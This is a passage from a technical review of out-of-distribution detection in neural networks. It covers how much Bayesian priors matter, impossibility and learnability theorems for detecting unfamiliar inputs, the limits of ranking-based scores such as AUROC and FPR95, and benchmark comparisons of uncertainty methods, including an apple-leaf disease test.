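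Their broader conclusion holds even without a collapse. Suppose the label at X = 1 is 1 for every value of J. The model then has no epistemic uncertainty about that label, although no training input resembled X = 1. Young gives a less artificial case with two Gaussian process models that differ only in how quickly their functions vary. Far from the data, both return to the same prior prediction, so a label there gives no information about which model is right. Epistemic uncertainty requires plausible models to disagree about the label, and they may agree even when the input is unfamiliar.

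### How much depends on the prior

Whether plausible models disagree about an unfamiliar input depends on the prior. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) studies this with infinitely wide networks. These are Gaussian processes, so Bayesian inference is exact, and any failure to detect unfamiliar inputs comes from the model itself rather than from an approximation.

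They begin with a Gaussian process that uses the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, the distance-based similarity that SNGP applies to features. The posterior variance has the form

constant − Σᵢ βᵢ(x) k(x, xᵢ)

The sum resembles a standard estimate of the density of the training inputs. Uncertainty starts equally high everywhere and falls only near the training data, a property required for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

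Infinitely wide ReLU networks have a different kernel, whose prior variance depends on the input. Henning and colleagues found no relation between this kernel and a distance. The next table compares posterior variances after one noise-free observation at (1, 0). The RBF kernel has a length scale of 1, and the ReLU network has one hidden layer and no biases.

| New input | RBF kernel | ReLU network |
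|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0.63 | 0 |
| (10, 0) | 1.00 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| (0, 10) | 1.00 | 89.9 |

The ReLU network's prediction at (10, 0) has no uncertainty, even though that point is far from the single observation at (1, 0). Without biases, multiplying the input of a ReLU network by ten multiplies its output by ten, so every function in the prior that fits the observation gives the same value at (10, 0). With biases, the uncertainty at such points is no longer exactly zero, but the prior variance still grows with the size of the input.

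RND has the same problem. If its predictor and target are both ReLU networks without biases, a predictor that matches the target exactly at one input also matches it at ten times that input, so the score there is zero. In this case RND agrees exactly with the ensemble and the Bayesian posterior, and all three fail to detect that the input is unfamiliar.

On a two-dimensional dataset with two clusters, Henning and colleagues found that the uncertainty of the RBF process followed the data closely, while that of an infinitely wide ReLU network followed it much less. They then sampled from the posterior of networks of finite width using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is accurate but slow. Even at moderate widths, the uncertainty resembled that of the infinitely wide networks. Their experiments cover only low-dimensional problems, but they point out that on larger problems, Bayesian networks often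 detect OOD inputs only slightly better than ordinary ones. They doubt that poor approximations of the posterior fully explain this.

A different architecture can give a better prior. D'Angelo and Henning show that networks with cosine activations, or with hidden units that respond only near a centre, have kernels similar to the RBF kernel. Designers can also keep the architecture and choose a prior over the weights that makes the resulting functions behave well. This currently works only on a region of inputs that the designer specifies in advance, and for unfamiliar inputs that region is usually unknown.

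## What can be guaranteed about detecting unfamiliar inputs

Each method so far works only if its assumption about where unfamiliar inputs lie is correct, and data from familiar inputs cannot confirm that assumption. Two situations can have the same familiar inputs but different unfamiliar ones. A learner trained only on familiar inputs gets the same data in both, so it has to use the same detector for both.

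### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose familiar inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Outliers are uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.5 in world A, and between 0.5 and 1 in world B. The table shows what happens if a detector accepts every input above a threshold.

| Threshold | Familiar inputs accepted | Outliers accepted in world A | Outliers accepted in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
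| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0% | 40% |

In world B, every threshold accepts outliers more often than familiar inputs. Accepting inputs below the threshold instead moves the failure to world A.

A more complicated rule doesn't help. Half of the familiar inputs lie in each half of the interval, so the share of familiar inputs that any detector accepts is the average of its outlier acceptance rates in the two worlds. In at least one world, it therefore accepts outliers at least as often as familiar inputs. For the same reason, any score's AUROC averages 50% across the two worlds. For example, treating larger numbers as more familiar gives 75% in world A and 25% in world B. Predictive entropy is also a score computed from the input, so it has the same limit if the network was trained only on familiar inputs.

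Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection without assumptions about which outliers matter. One can object that the outliers in this example are values that familiar inputs also take. Excluding this overlap helps, but it is not enough.

### Risk and learnability

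Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend a 2022 conference paper that asked when a learner can succeed. They give all outliers one extra label, K + 1. A detector h assigns each input either a known class or this extra label. Its risk is

R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

where R_in is the average loss on familiar inputs, R_out is the average loss on outliers, and α is the share of outliers in use. If every error has a loss of 1, a detector with R_in = 0.1 and R_out = 0.3 has a risk of 0.14 when α = 0.2 and 0.20 when α = 0.5.

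A *domain* is a distribution of familiar inputs paired with a distribution of outliers. Detection is *learnable* for a family of domains and a set H of detectors if some algorithm A, given n familiar examples S, satisfies

average over S of [R_α(A(S)) − min R_α(h)] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0

for every domain in the family and every α. The minimum is over the detectors in H (strictly, it is an infimum, the lowest value that they can approach).

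Fang and colleagues prove that learnability requires the *linear condition*:

min R_α(h) = (1 − α) min R_in(h) + α min R_out(h)

The condition requires that a single detector can come as close as we like to both the best result on familiar inputs and the best result on outliers. The learner doesn't know α, so its detector has to be nearly optimal for every α. For a family with only one domain and an unknown α, the condition is also sufficient.

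World A violates it. Accepting everything gives R_in = 0 and rejecting everything gives R_out = 0, so the right side is zero. But when α = 0.5, the lowest possible risk is 0.25, which comes from rejecting every input below 0.5. When α = 0.2, accepting everything is best and has a risk of 0.2. So even someone who knew both distributions exactly could not choose the best detector without knowing α.

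AUROC doesn't depend on α, but it has a similar condition. The best AUROC against a mixture of two kinds of outlier must equal the weighted average of the best AUROCs against each kind. In the example, the best AUROC is 75% against either kind alone and 50% against an equal mixture.

### The impossibility theorems

The linear condition leads to three negative results about risk.

- **Overlap.** If familiar inputs and outliers overlap in some domain, and min R_in(h) = min R_out(h) = 0, detection is not learnable.
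- **All domains.** Let φ(H) be the set of accept-or-reject rules that H allows. If |φ(H)| > 1, detection is not learnable for the family of all domains. In words, learning fails whenever there is more than one rule to choose from.
- **Disjoint supports.** Let the family contain every domain in which familiar inputs and outliers occupy separate regions, supp(D_in) ∩ supp(D_out) = ∅. Detection is not learnable if φ(H) has a finite VC dimension, detectors in H can accept arbitrarily many inputs, and for every input some detector in H rejects it.

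The *VC dimension* of a set of rules is the largest number of points that the rules can divide in every possible way. A finite VC dimension makes ordinary supervised learning possible, but here it limits the shapes of the regions a detector can accept. Suppose H contains the detectors that accept a single interval, which have a VC dimension of 2. If half the familiar inputs lie between 0 and 1, half lie between 2 and 3, and all the outliers lie between 1.2 and 1.8, no interval can include all the familiar inputs without also including the outliers.

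Fang and colleagues prove matching results for AUROC. For the family of all domains, learning fails if two of the available scores, r and r′, rank some pair of inputs x and x′ in opposite orders, so that r(x) > r(x′) but r′(x) < r′(x′).

### When detection becomes learnable

If the set of possible inputs is finite, detection can be learnable when the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs have disjoint supports. In this setting, with one known class and mild conditions on the hypothesis space H, detection is learnable if and only if H contains every accept-or-reject rule, except perhaps the one that rejects everything. A related theorem shows that for fully connected ReLU networks, and for detectors that threshold their softmax confidence or energy, some architecture makes detection learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite.

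Fang and colleagues present this as theoretical support for softmax and energy scores, but the support is weak. They prove that a large enough network can express the necessary detectors and that some algorithm can choose among them, but not that ordinary training is such an algorithm. With one class, an algorithm could accept only the exact inputs seen in training, since this never accepts an outlier and eventually covers nearly all familiar inputs. But covering them could take an impractical number of training examples, because there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images in CIFAR-10's format.

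Another theorem allows only finitely many distributions of familiar inputs, in a bounded space. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each of these distributions and every ε > 0, some h in H satisfies

R_in(h) ≤ min R_in + ε and R_out(h) ≤ min R_out + ε

for every outlier distribution paired with it. This *compatibility condition* requires one detector to serve all the possible worlds. The excess risk then shrinks at a rate just slower than 1/√n.

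Another theorem assumes that the outliers are not too concentrated. Specifically, an equal mixture of familiar inputs and outliers must have a density f with 1/b ≤ f ≤ b relative to a fixed measure μ of finite total size. With b = 2, a region of size 0.001 under μ can contain at most 0.4% of the outliers, so they can't all lie in a tiny gap between familiar inputs. Under this assumption, detection is learnable if some detector in H makes no errors and H has a finite Natarajan dimension (a version of the VC dimension for several classes).

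For near-OOD inputs, Fang and colleagues call the feasibility of detection an open question, because some of these tasks may involve overlap.

### Uniform and non-uniform learning

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, allow any accept-or-reject rule, so a failure can't come from limits on the detector's form. They call learnability *uniform* if a single sample size N(ε, δ), the same for every domain in the family, is enough to bring the risk within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. In *non-uniform* learnability, the sample size can depend on the domain because the algorithm can determine when it has enough data.

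Disjoint supports aren't enough for either kind. Suppose familiar inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 except for a gap of width 0.001, and all the outliers lie in the gap. Even without the gap, 100 familiar inputs would all miss that region about 90% of the time, so the learner usually can't tell whether the gap exists. A narrower gap can cause the same problem for a larger sample. A detector that accepts a share v of the interval accepts outliers in a randomly placed gap with probability about v, so it does no better than chance.

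Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no learning rule can guarantee an expected risk below α(1 − α) for all domains with disjoint supports. Averaging over the position of the gap gives a higher limit, the smaller of α and 1 − α, which a detector can match by accepting everything or rejecting everything. With α = 0.2, the two limits are 0.16 and 0.20.

They use a similar construction to disprove the 2022 paper's conjecture that compatibility suffices when H is learnable in the ordinary supervised sense. In the counterexample, each detector accepts the whole interval except one point, and the VC dimension is only 1.

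Further assumptions make several of the negative results positive.

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than τ apart | Yes | If familiar inputs have a bounded spread |
| Disjoint supports, one smooth density | Yes | If familiar inputs have a bounded spread |
| Disjoint supports, convex familiar region | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
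| The same, and familiar inputs have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

Their general procedure accepts an input only if no domain consistent with the training data could produce it as an outlier. When the supports of the familiar and outlier distributions are more than τ apart, a detector can accept every input within τ of a training input. It then never accepts an outlier, but it may reject some familiar inputs.

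To bound those errors, Garov and Chaudhuri divide the space into M small cubes. One training input in a cube is enough for the detector to accept the whole cube. If the familiar inputs have n dimensions and a diameter below R, a sufficient sample size is

N = (M/ε) log(M/δ), with M < (2√n · R/τ)ⁿ

The paper prints log(M/ε), but its proof gives log(M/δ). With R = 10τ and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 2,400 examples in one dimension, 155,000 in two and 9 × 10²⁰ in ten. Fewer examples may be enough if the data fill only a small part of the space, but the theorem doesn't show that a practical image dataset is large enough.

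Without a limit on R, no sample size works for every domain. Take 300 widely separated points, of which 200 are familiar and 100 are outliers. After 100 training examples, at least 100 familiar points remain unseen, and the learner can't distinguish them from the outliers.

The result for smooth densities doesn't need a gap between the supports. It assumes that the density of either the familiar inputs or the outliers is *Hölder continuous*, meaning |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C|x − y|^γ, with C and γ known. If the outliers have such a density on a line, with C = γ = 1, their density is zero at every familiar input, so at most 1% of them can lie within 0.1 of any given familiar input. The detector can then accept small regions around the training inputs. If the familiar density is smooth instead, it falls towards zero near the outliers, so the detector accepts only regions where training inputs are common.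 These are among the few positive results that apply to near-OOD inputs.

If the familiar region is convex, the detector can accept the convex hull of the training data, which is the smallest convex region that contains them. This fails when nearly all familiar inputs lie exactly on a circle, because new points on the circle fall outside the polygon formed by the old ones. Requiring the distribution to have a density rules out this case, but the data can still lie arbitrarily close to the circle, so no fixed sample size is enough for every such distribution.

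### Learning from positive examples alone

Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, treat detection with one known class as learning from positive examples only. They assume that the familiar region belongs to a known class H of regions and that all outliers lie outside it. An older theorem that they cite states that this is learnable, for every distribution of inputs, if and only if

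VC(H∩) < ∞

where H∩ contains all finite intersections of regions in H. The learner accepts only the points that belong to every region in H containing the training data.

If H contains all intervals, a learner trained on inputs at 0.2 and 0.9 accepts everything between them. Intersections of intervals are still intervals, so learning succeeds. Half-planes have a VC dimension of only 3, but their intersections include polygons with any number of sides, so learning fails. The theorem also explains Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample, because the intersection of intervals that each lack one point can exclude any finite set of points.

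Ben-David and colleagues also study learners that must output a region from H, just as a neural network can output only detectors that its architecture can express. In one example, the allowed regions are {1}, {2} and every {1, 2, i} with i ≥ 3. If the learner has seen both 1s and 2s but nothing else, the safe answer is {1, 2}, which is not allowed. It can instead pick i at random from 1,000 values and output {1, 2, i}, which wrongly accepts any given outlier with a probability of at most 1/1,000. They prove that this kind of learning requires H to have a finite VC dimension and to let the learner spread its errors across many regions, so that it is unlikely to accept any given outlier. Some families can be learned only by choosing regions at random in this way.

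### Abstention relative to a hypothesis class

*Exactness at Inference* (September 2026) argues that whether training data determine an answer depends on the hypotheses under consideration. If so, an uncertainty estimate computed afterwards from an ensemble or from distance to the training data can't reliably show when to abstain, because it doesn't include the rule that connects the data to the new input.

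The paper's experiment uses the function sin(x² + y²). The training data are 1,200 points in a quarter ring between radii 1 and 2.2, and the test points lie between radii 2.2 and 4. A search over formulas recovered the function exactly. The function repeats whenever u = x² + y² increases by 2π, so some distant test points have the same value as points inside the training range, where u runs from 1 to 4.84. At radius 3, u is 9, and subtracting 2π gives 2.72, which is inside that range, so periodicity determines the function's value there. Radius 2.5 is closer to the training data, but periodicity doesn't determine the value because u is 6.25, which doesn't correspond to any u in the training range.

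It determined the answer for 56.3% of the test points.

| | Determined by periodicity | Not determined |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance to nearest training point | 1.16 | 0.82 |
| Mean disagreement in an ensemble of six | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Mean error of the ensemble | 4.43 | 4.21 |

Distance and disagreement both tended to be higher on inputs where periodicity determined the answer. They were therefore worse than chance at detecting inputs where it did not, with AUROCs of about 31% and 33%.

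A system that uses the ensemble's predictions should reject the determined points, because the ensemble's average error there was 4.43 on a function that stays between −1 and 1. The paper calls rejecting these points "false abstention", but it is a mistake only for a system that has the formula.

Which points are determined also depends on the constraint one uses. Periodicity fixes 56.3% of the answers, and the recovered formula fixes all of them. The training data cover only 0.61 of a period, so they aren't enough to prove that the function repeats. A function that equals sin(u) up to u = 4.84 and stays constant afterwards fits them equally well. Preferring the sine requires an assumption, such as that the true function has a short formula.

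This supports the claim that whether to abstain depends on the hypothesis class, but it isn't a general argument against uncertainty estimates. The periodic Gaussian process that D'Angelo and Henning studied includes such a rule in its prior, and its uncertainty reflects that rule. The experiment covers one noise-free function of two variables. According to the paper, its criterion is not a theorem, and its analysis of continuous functions covers only regression networks with unbounded outputs. The argument doesn't directly apply to objects from unknown classes, because they have no correct label to determine.

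### What the methods assume

A theorem can guarantee high entropy on specified inputs, but to guarantee that outliers are detected, we must also assume that the outliers are among those inputs and that familiar inputs get lower entropy. The main methods rely on different assumptions of this kind, which are usually left unstated.

| Method | Assumption about unfamiliar inputs | Possible exception |
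|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | They lack the features that favour one known class | A new animal with dog-like features |
| Outlier exposure | The network generalises to them from the surrogates | An object closer to a known class than to any surrogate |
| Distance-aware networks | Their features lie farther from the training data than those of new familiar inputs | An object whose distinctive features the network discards |
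| Density models | They fall where the estimated density is low | A very simple image |
| Ensembles and Bayesian networks | Plausible models disagree about them | An input on which all members make the same error |
| Asymptotic repairs | They lie extremely far from the data | An ordinary photograph of an unknown object |

Some proofs state their assumptions explicitly. Choi and colleagues' guarantee requires auxiliary data that represent the outliers. Morteza and Li (2021) prove guarantees for a detector in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, and according to Garov and Chaudhuri, these guarantees apply to Gaussian mixtures. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) identifies the less visible assumption that a method's scores have a single peak and an exponential tail. This assumption suits a yes-or-no decision but not several distinct kinds of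 outlier.

Unlabelled inputs from deployment can replace some of these assumptions with evidence. If half of all inputs in the two-worlds example are outliers, 75% of inputs fall below 0.5 in world A and 25% in world B, so a batch of inputs would soon show which world they came from. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest studying detectors that receive such a batch.

They also point out that learnability concerns the worst domain in a family, whereas nobody chooses real outliers to defeat a particular detector. The impossibility theorems therefore don't predict failure on any given dataset. Garov and Chaudhuri propose analysing average risk instead, but this requires weighting the different kinds of outlier, which adds another assumption about which inputs the system will encounter.

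## What benchmark scores do and do not show

A benchmark tests a method's assumption about unfamiliar inputs only on the outliers in its test sets. A method can do well on those outliers despite the impossibility theorems, partly because of how AUROC and FPR95 work and partly because of which images the test sets contain.

### Scores that depend only on ranking

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that two scores have the same AUROC for every pair of in-distribution and OOD distributions if and only if one is a strictly increasing function of the other. Scores related in this way also have the same FPR95.

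Suppose a network with two classes has a predictive entropy of 0.01 on every familiar input and 0.02 on every unfamiliar one. Its AUROC is 100% and its FPR95 is 0%, but its softmax confidence only falls from about 99.9% on familiar inputs to 99.7% on unfamiliar ones. A second network with entropies of 0.01 and 0.69 gets the same two scores. The difference matters when the probabilities are used to make decisions. If a rejection counts as one-fifth as bad as an error, Chow's rule is to answer when confidence is above 0.8, so the first network would answer every unfamiliar input and the second would reject them all.

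AUROC can also rise without any new information about unfamiliar inputs, because temperature scaling can change the order of the confidences when there are more than two classes. With ten classes, for example, logits of (5, 0, …, 0) give a confidence of 0.94, and logits of (2, 0, −10, …, −10) give 0.88. Dividing the logits by 2 changes these confidences to 0.58 and 0.72, which reverses their order. This may be why temperature scaling, fitted only to familiar images, had an AUROC of 80.3% on far-OOD images in the ImageNet tests of Hofman and colleagues, compared with 77.9% for an ordinary network.

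Neither measure depends on how common outliers are. Suppose a detector with an FPR95 of 40% processes 100,000 inputs, 100 of them outliers. It rejects 60 of the outliers and 4,995 familiar inputs, so only about 1% of its rejections are outliers.

### The choice of test outliers

OpenOOD tests ImageNet networks on five collections of outliers. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results on them for the softmax confidence of Swin-T, a small vision transformer.

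| Test set | Contents | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Classes easily confused with known ones | 71.8% | 80.9% |
| NINCO | Hand-checked images in 64 categories | 81.7% | 61.2% |
| iNaturalist | Wild species | 89.9% | 37.3% |
| Textures | Close-ups of surfaces | 83.3% | 60.9% |
| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs | 85.8% | 49.3% |

The same detector accepts 37% of the outliers in one collection and 81% in another, so its average depends heavily on which collections the benchmark includes.

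An average can also hide a complete failure on one category. Li and colleagues found that scores based on the logits did no better than guessing on the "striped" images in Textures. Textures has 47 categories of equal size, so its overall AUROC is the average of the categories' AUROCs. A detector that scored 85% on 46 categories and 50%, which is equivalent to guessing, on the last would still score 84.3% overall.

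Some test sets contain mistakes. According to Hofman and colleagues, NINCO's creators inspected each of its 5,879 images because earlier sets of outliers for ImageNet were contaminated. Differences between image collections can also make detection easier than it would be in practice. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) avoids these differences by drawing its outliers from ImageNet's own validation set.

Researchers often have outliers available when they tune a method. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tests 21 methods on 56 ResNet-50 networks and chooses their settings using a validation set that includes OOD images. This treats the methods equally, but the results are for detectors tuned with access to some outliers.

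Rankings also depend on the network. On Swin-T, softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 82.5%. Two newer methods that combine features and logits did worse, with 71.1% for SCALE and 45.4% (below chance) for ASH. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) takes its figures for competing methods from the original papers and the OpenOOD leaderboard, so differences in training may affect the ranking.

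### Ambiguous known inputs and confident mistakes

Li and colleagues argue that better test sets would not solve the problem, because being unsure of an input's label is different from being unsure where the input came from.

Suppose a network trained on cats, dogs and trucks gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5 each for a picture that could show either, and gives "dog" a probability of 0.99 for a picture of a sheep. The entropies of these predictions are 0.69 and about 0.06. A detector that rejects inputs with entropy above a threshold therefore can't reject the sheep without also rejecting the ambiguous picture.

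Both errors occur in practice. The ImageNet photographs with several correct labels are familiar inputs with high entropy, and uncertainty scores separated them from new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. The opposite error occurred when Li and colleagues trained a small network on the automobiles and trucks in CIFAR-10 and then showed it dogs. The network confidently classified clear pictures of dogs as trucks, and its confidence on dogs was nearly identical to its confidence on real trucks.

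Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet or larger datasets, softmax confidence had an average FPR95 of 66.5% with ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist as outliers. The largest logit, the energy and the entropy each averaged over 60%.

The figures were even worse in a language experiment that used BART, a network, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BART was right on 96.3% of familiar test pairs, but softmax confidence had an FPR95 of 95.6% on SNLI, a dataset built from image captions, and 82.6% on QNLI, which comes from questions about Wikipedia. The SNLI figure is weak evidence of a fault because SNLI uses the same three labels, so a confident answer may well be correct even though FPR95 counts it as an error.

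### What the features contain

Detectors that measure distance between features avoid confusing an ambiguous label with an unfamiliar input, but they are vulnerable to feature collapse. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 that distinguished aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. When they used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs as unfamiliar inputs, the AUROC was 53.7%, barely above chance, because the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats.

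To estimate how much of the error comes from overlap between the features of familiar images and outliers, researchers trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on features from four ImageNet networks. It learned from examples of both groups, which a real detector wouldn't have. Even with this large advantage, it couldn't cleanly separate the groups on the harder test sets and failed on many images. A nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't, so the researchers' claim that the remaining error is irreducible for any feature-based method is too strong.

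A second source of error is features that are irrelevant to the outliers. Li and colleagues used a set of familiar images and outliers to find the 32 to 256 feature directions that gave the best detection. Measuring distance only along these directions raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set of outliers were worse for others. For example, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection there but reduced it on Textures and iNaturalist. A designer who doesn't know which outliers to expect can't reliably choose the best directions.

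Combining distance with softmax confidence helped some networks on Textures, but the gains were not consistent across test sets. No combination can help where the features overlap.

Density models have a related difficulty, which Li and colleagues illustrate with a dataset of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. Suppose dogs and cats are equally common. Each dog breed then has a probability of 1/2,000 and each cat breed 1/20, so a perfect model of breeds makes any dog look 100 times as unusual as any cat. This doesn't help someone who wants to detect animals other than dogs and cats. The right level of detail depends on what the user counts as unfamiliar.

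The choice of test set also strongly affects results for the Diffusion Transformer, a large image generator. Li and colleagues used the model's training loss as a score, which detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed badly on Textures. The model could often reconstruct noisy pictures of textures accurately, although it had been trained only on ImageNet.

### Larger networks and more training data

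Larger networks trained on more varied data usually detect outliers better. The next table compares the FPR95 of softmax confidence for an ordinary ResNet-50 and for ViT-G/14, a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data.

| Test set | ResNet-50 | ViT-G/14 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD | 77.4% | 56.2% |
| Textures | 66.2% | 48.0% |

The improvement is substantial, but the larger network still accepts about half of the outliers. On ImageNet-OOD, Li and colleagues found that the oracle's error fell very slowly with scale and was still above 5% for ViT-G/14. The best practical detector performed much worse than the oracle, and choosing the right feature directions would have closed much of the gap. This suggests that large networks often learn the features needed for detection, and that identifying those features is harder than learning them.

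They also compared accuracy with detection in 54 networks. Up to an accuracy of about 75% on ImageNet, AUROC rose roughly in line with accuracy. Above that, the pretraining data mattered more. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with many more classes, detected ImageNet-OOD images much better than others of similar accuracy. But ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already trained on the "unknown" classes. Their good scores are therefore weak evidence that they can detect objects missing from their pretraining data. For a network trained on much of the internet, it is hard to find test images that are certainly new.

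### Recent comparisons of uncertainty methods

The 2026 tests by Hofman and colleagues, in which SNGP did worse than an ordinary network, covered 23 methods. They used ResNet-50s for ImageNet and ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROCs for some of the methods, averaged over three runs. The two credal methods build a set of distributions from the predictions of several networks. The posterior network is an evidential network that gets its evidence from a density over features.

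| Method | ImageNet near | ImageNet far | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 77.7% | 77.9% | 87.2% | 91.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 78.3% | 82.0% | 90.1% | 92.8% |
| Laplace approximation | 78.5% | 82.1% | 86.8% | 90.1% |
| Credal wrapper | 80.0% | 82.8% | 91.8% | 95.2% |
| Credal relative likelihood | 80.6% | 82.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Evidential deep learning | 73.5% | 74.3% | 86.1% | 89.0% |
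| Posterior network | 54.7% | 56.4% | 83.7% | 88.7% |

On ImageNet, the ensemble scored 4.1 points higher than the ordinary network on far-OOD images but only 0.6 points higher on near-OOD images. Training an ensemble took about 25 hours, compared with 3 for a single network. The two evidential methods performed poorly, which fits the theoretical objections to their losses, but low AUROC scores don't prove that the flaws in those losses are the cause.

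The methods rank differently on different datasets. The Laplace approximation did better than the ordinary network on ImageNet but worse on CIFAR-10. Another evidential method, the natural posterior network, had AUROCs of 25.6% and 22.0% on CIFAR-10. Reversing its score would give 74.4% and 78.0%, but discovering that the score needs reversing requires outliers.

The ranking of methods also depends on how their predictions are converted into an uncertainty score. Hofman and colleagues repeated the test, replacing mutual information with a measure that is zero whenever all the sampled predictions favour the same class. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on detecting CIFAR-100 images, this lowered the AUROC of SNGP from 84.7% to 56.3%. The AUROC of dropout, which samples predictions by switching off random units, fell from 83.8% to 60.8%. SNGP therefore went from slightly ahead of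 dropout to behind it, although the trained networks were the same.

In an earlier comparison, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested whether aleatoric and epistemic scores measure different things in practice. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two scores was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods that produce both. Some correlation is expected because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but they estimated that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

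The aleatoric score was almost always better than the epistemic score at detecting OOD images, contrary to the usual advice. But the OOD images were ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions, and their labels had not changed, so this was a test of covariate shift. Blurring also removes information about the label, so part of the extra uncertainty is aleatoric. The result is therefore weaker evidence about detecting images from new classes, where ensembles' epistemic scores did fairly well in the 2026 tests.

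The same comparison shows how much a method's advantage can depend on tuning. The best detector was a version of the Mahalanobis distance. It was the only method whose detector had trained on a mixture of clean images and images corrupted as severely as the test images. Its advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues made the corruptions one level more severe. They also found that the methods' results on CIFAR-10 were poor predictors of their results on ImageNet. The rank correlation between the two was below 0.5 on nine of thirteen tasks.

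### A test on apple leaves

Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tested outlier detection on a more specialised task, sorting photographs of apple leaves into five classes (four diseases and "healthy"). The outliers were cars, textures and flowers. Methods that train on outliers used 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a collection of objects that ImageNet networks tend to misclassify confidently. The table gives AUROCs.

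| Training | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, softmax confidence | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Separate yes-or-no output per class | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy training | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Extra class for outliers | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

(The text gives 58% for softmax confidence on flowers, which is roughly what 41.5% becomes when the score is reversed.)

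Softmax confidence was close to useless for detecting cars and flowers, scoring far below the 75% to 99% that Pearce and colleagues reported for image benchmarks. Most methods found cars about as hard to detect as flowers, even though cars look much less like leaves. The ordinary network's features did contain useful information, since the distance to the five nearest training images gave an AUROC of 81% on flowers. The weakness in this test was therefore in the softmax score, not in the features as it was in the test with cats and dogs.

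The near-perfect result for the extra class shows that cars, textures and flowers are easy to separate from leaves once a network has trained on varied outliers. None of the test sets contained a new leaf disease, which would probably be much harder to detect and might be the unfamiliar input that matters most to a grower. The study also used one small architecture and limited tuning, so the differences between the better methods may not hold elsewhere.

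### When a reliable ranking is enough

Many users don't need a guarantee about every possible input. If the operator of an orchard camera knows that most unusable pictures show flowers, hands or machinery, a detector that reliably ranks those pictures is useful even if no one can prove why it works.

A test can put an upper bound on how often a detector accepts outliers from a fixed source. Suppose the detector rejects all of 300 outliers drawn at random from that source. If its true acceptance rate were 1% or more, it would reject all 300 at most about 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). The operator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, without any theory of the network. The bound no longer holds if the source changes, and it requires outliers from the real setting, which public benchmarks don't supply.

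Uncertainty scores can also remain useful when the inputs shift. Mucsányi and colleagues corrupted ImageNet images more and more severely until accuracy fell below 25%. For every method except the Mahalanobis distance, the scores still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. On CIFAR-10, though, the scores got worse as accuracy fell.

Useful detection methods have also appeared before the theory that explains them. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed softmax confidence as a detection score in 2016, five years before Pearce and colleagues explained why it often works. Outlier exposure dates from 2018, and Bitterwolf and colleagues derived what it estimates in 2022. Researchers who rejected both methods until someone had justified them would have gone without useful detectors.

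Theory has revealed failures that the usual tests miss. The proof that ReLU networks become overconfident on inputs far from the training data led researchers to test such inputs. Outlier exposure failed completely on them, despite its good benchmark score.

It is most reasonable to rely on test results when the likely outliers are known and share some structure. Li and colleagues accept that an extra class can work under these conditions, and the apple-leaf results are consistent with this. They contrast this with autonomous driving, where the unfamiliar objects on a road differ each time. They also advise deciding first whether the system should detect a shift at all. A hospital that buys a new scanner may prefer a network that reads the new images correctly to one that flags them all as unfamiliar, but a detection benchmark doesn't measure how accurately a network reads unfamiliar images.
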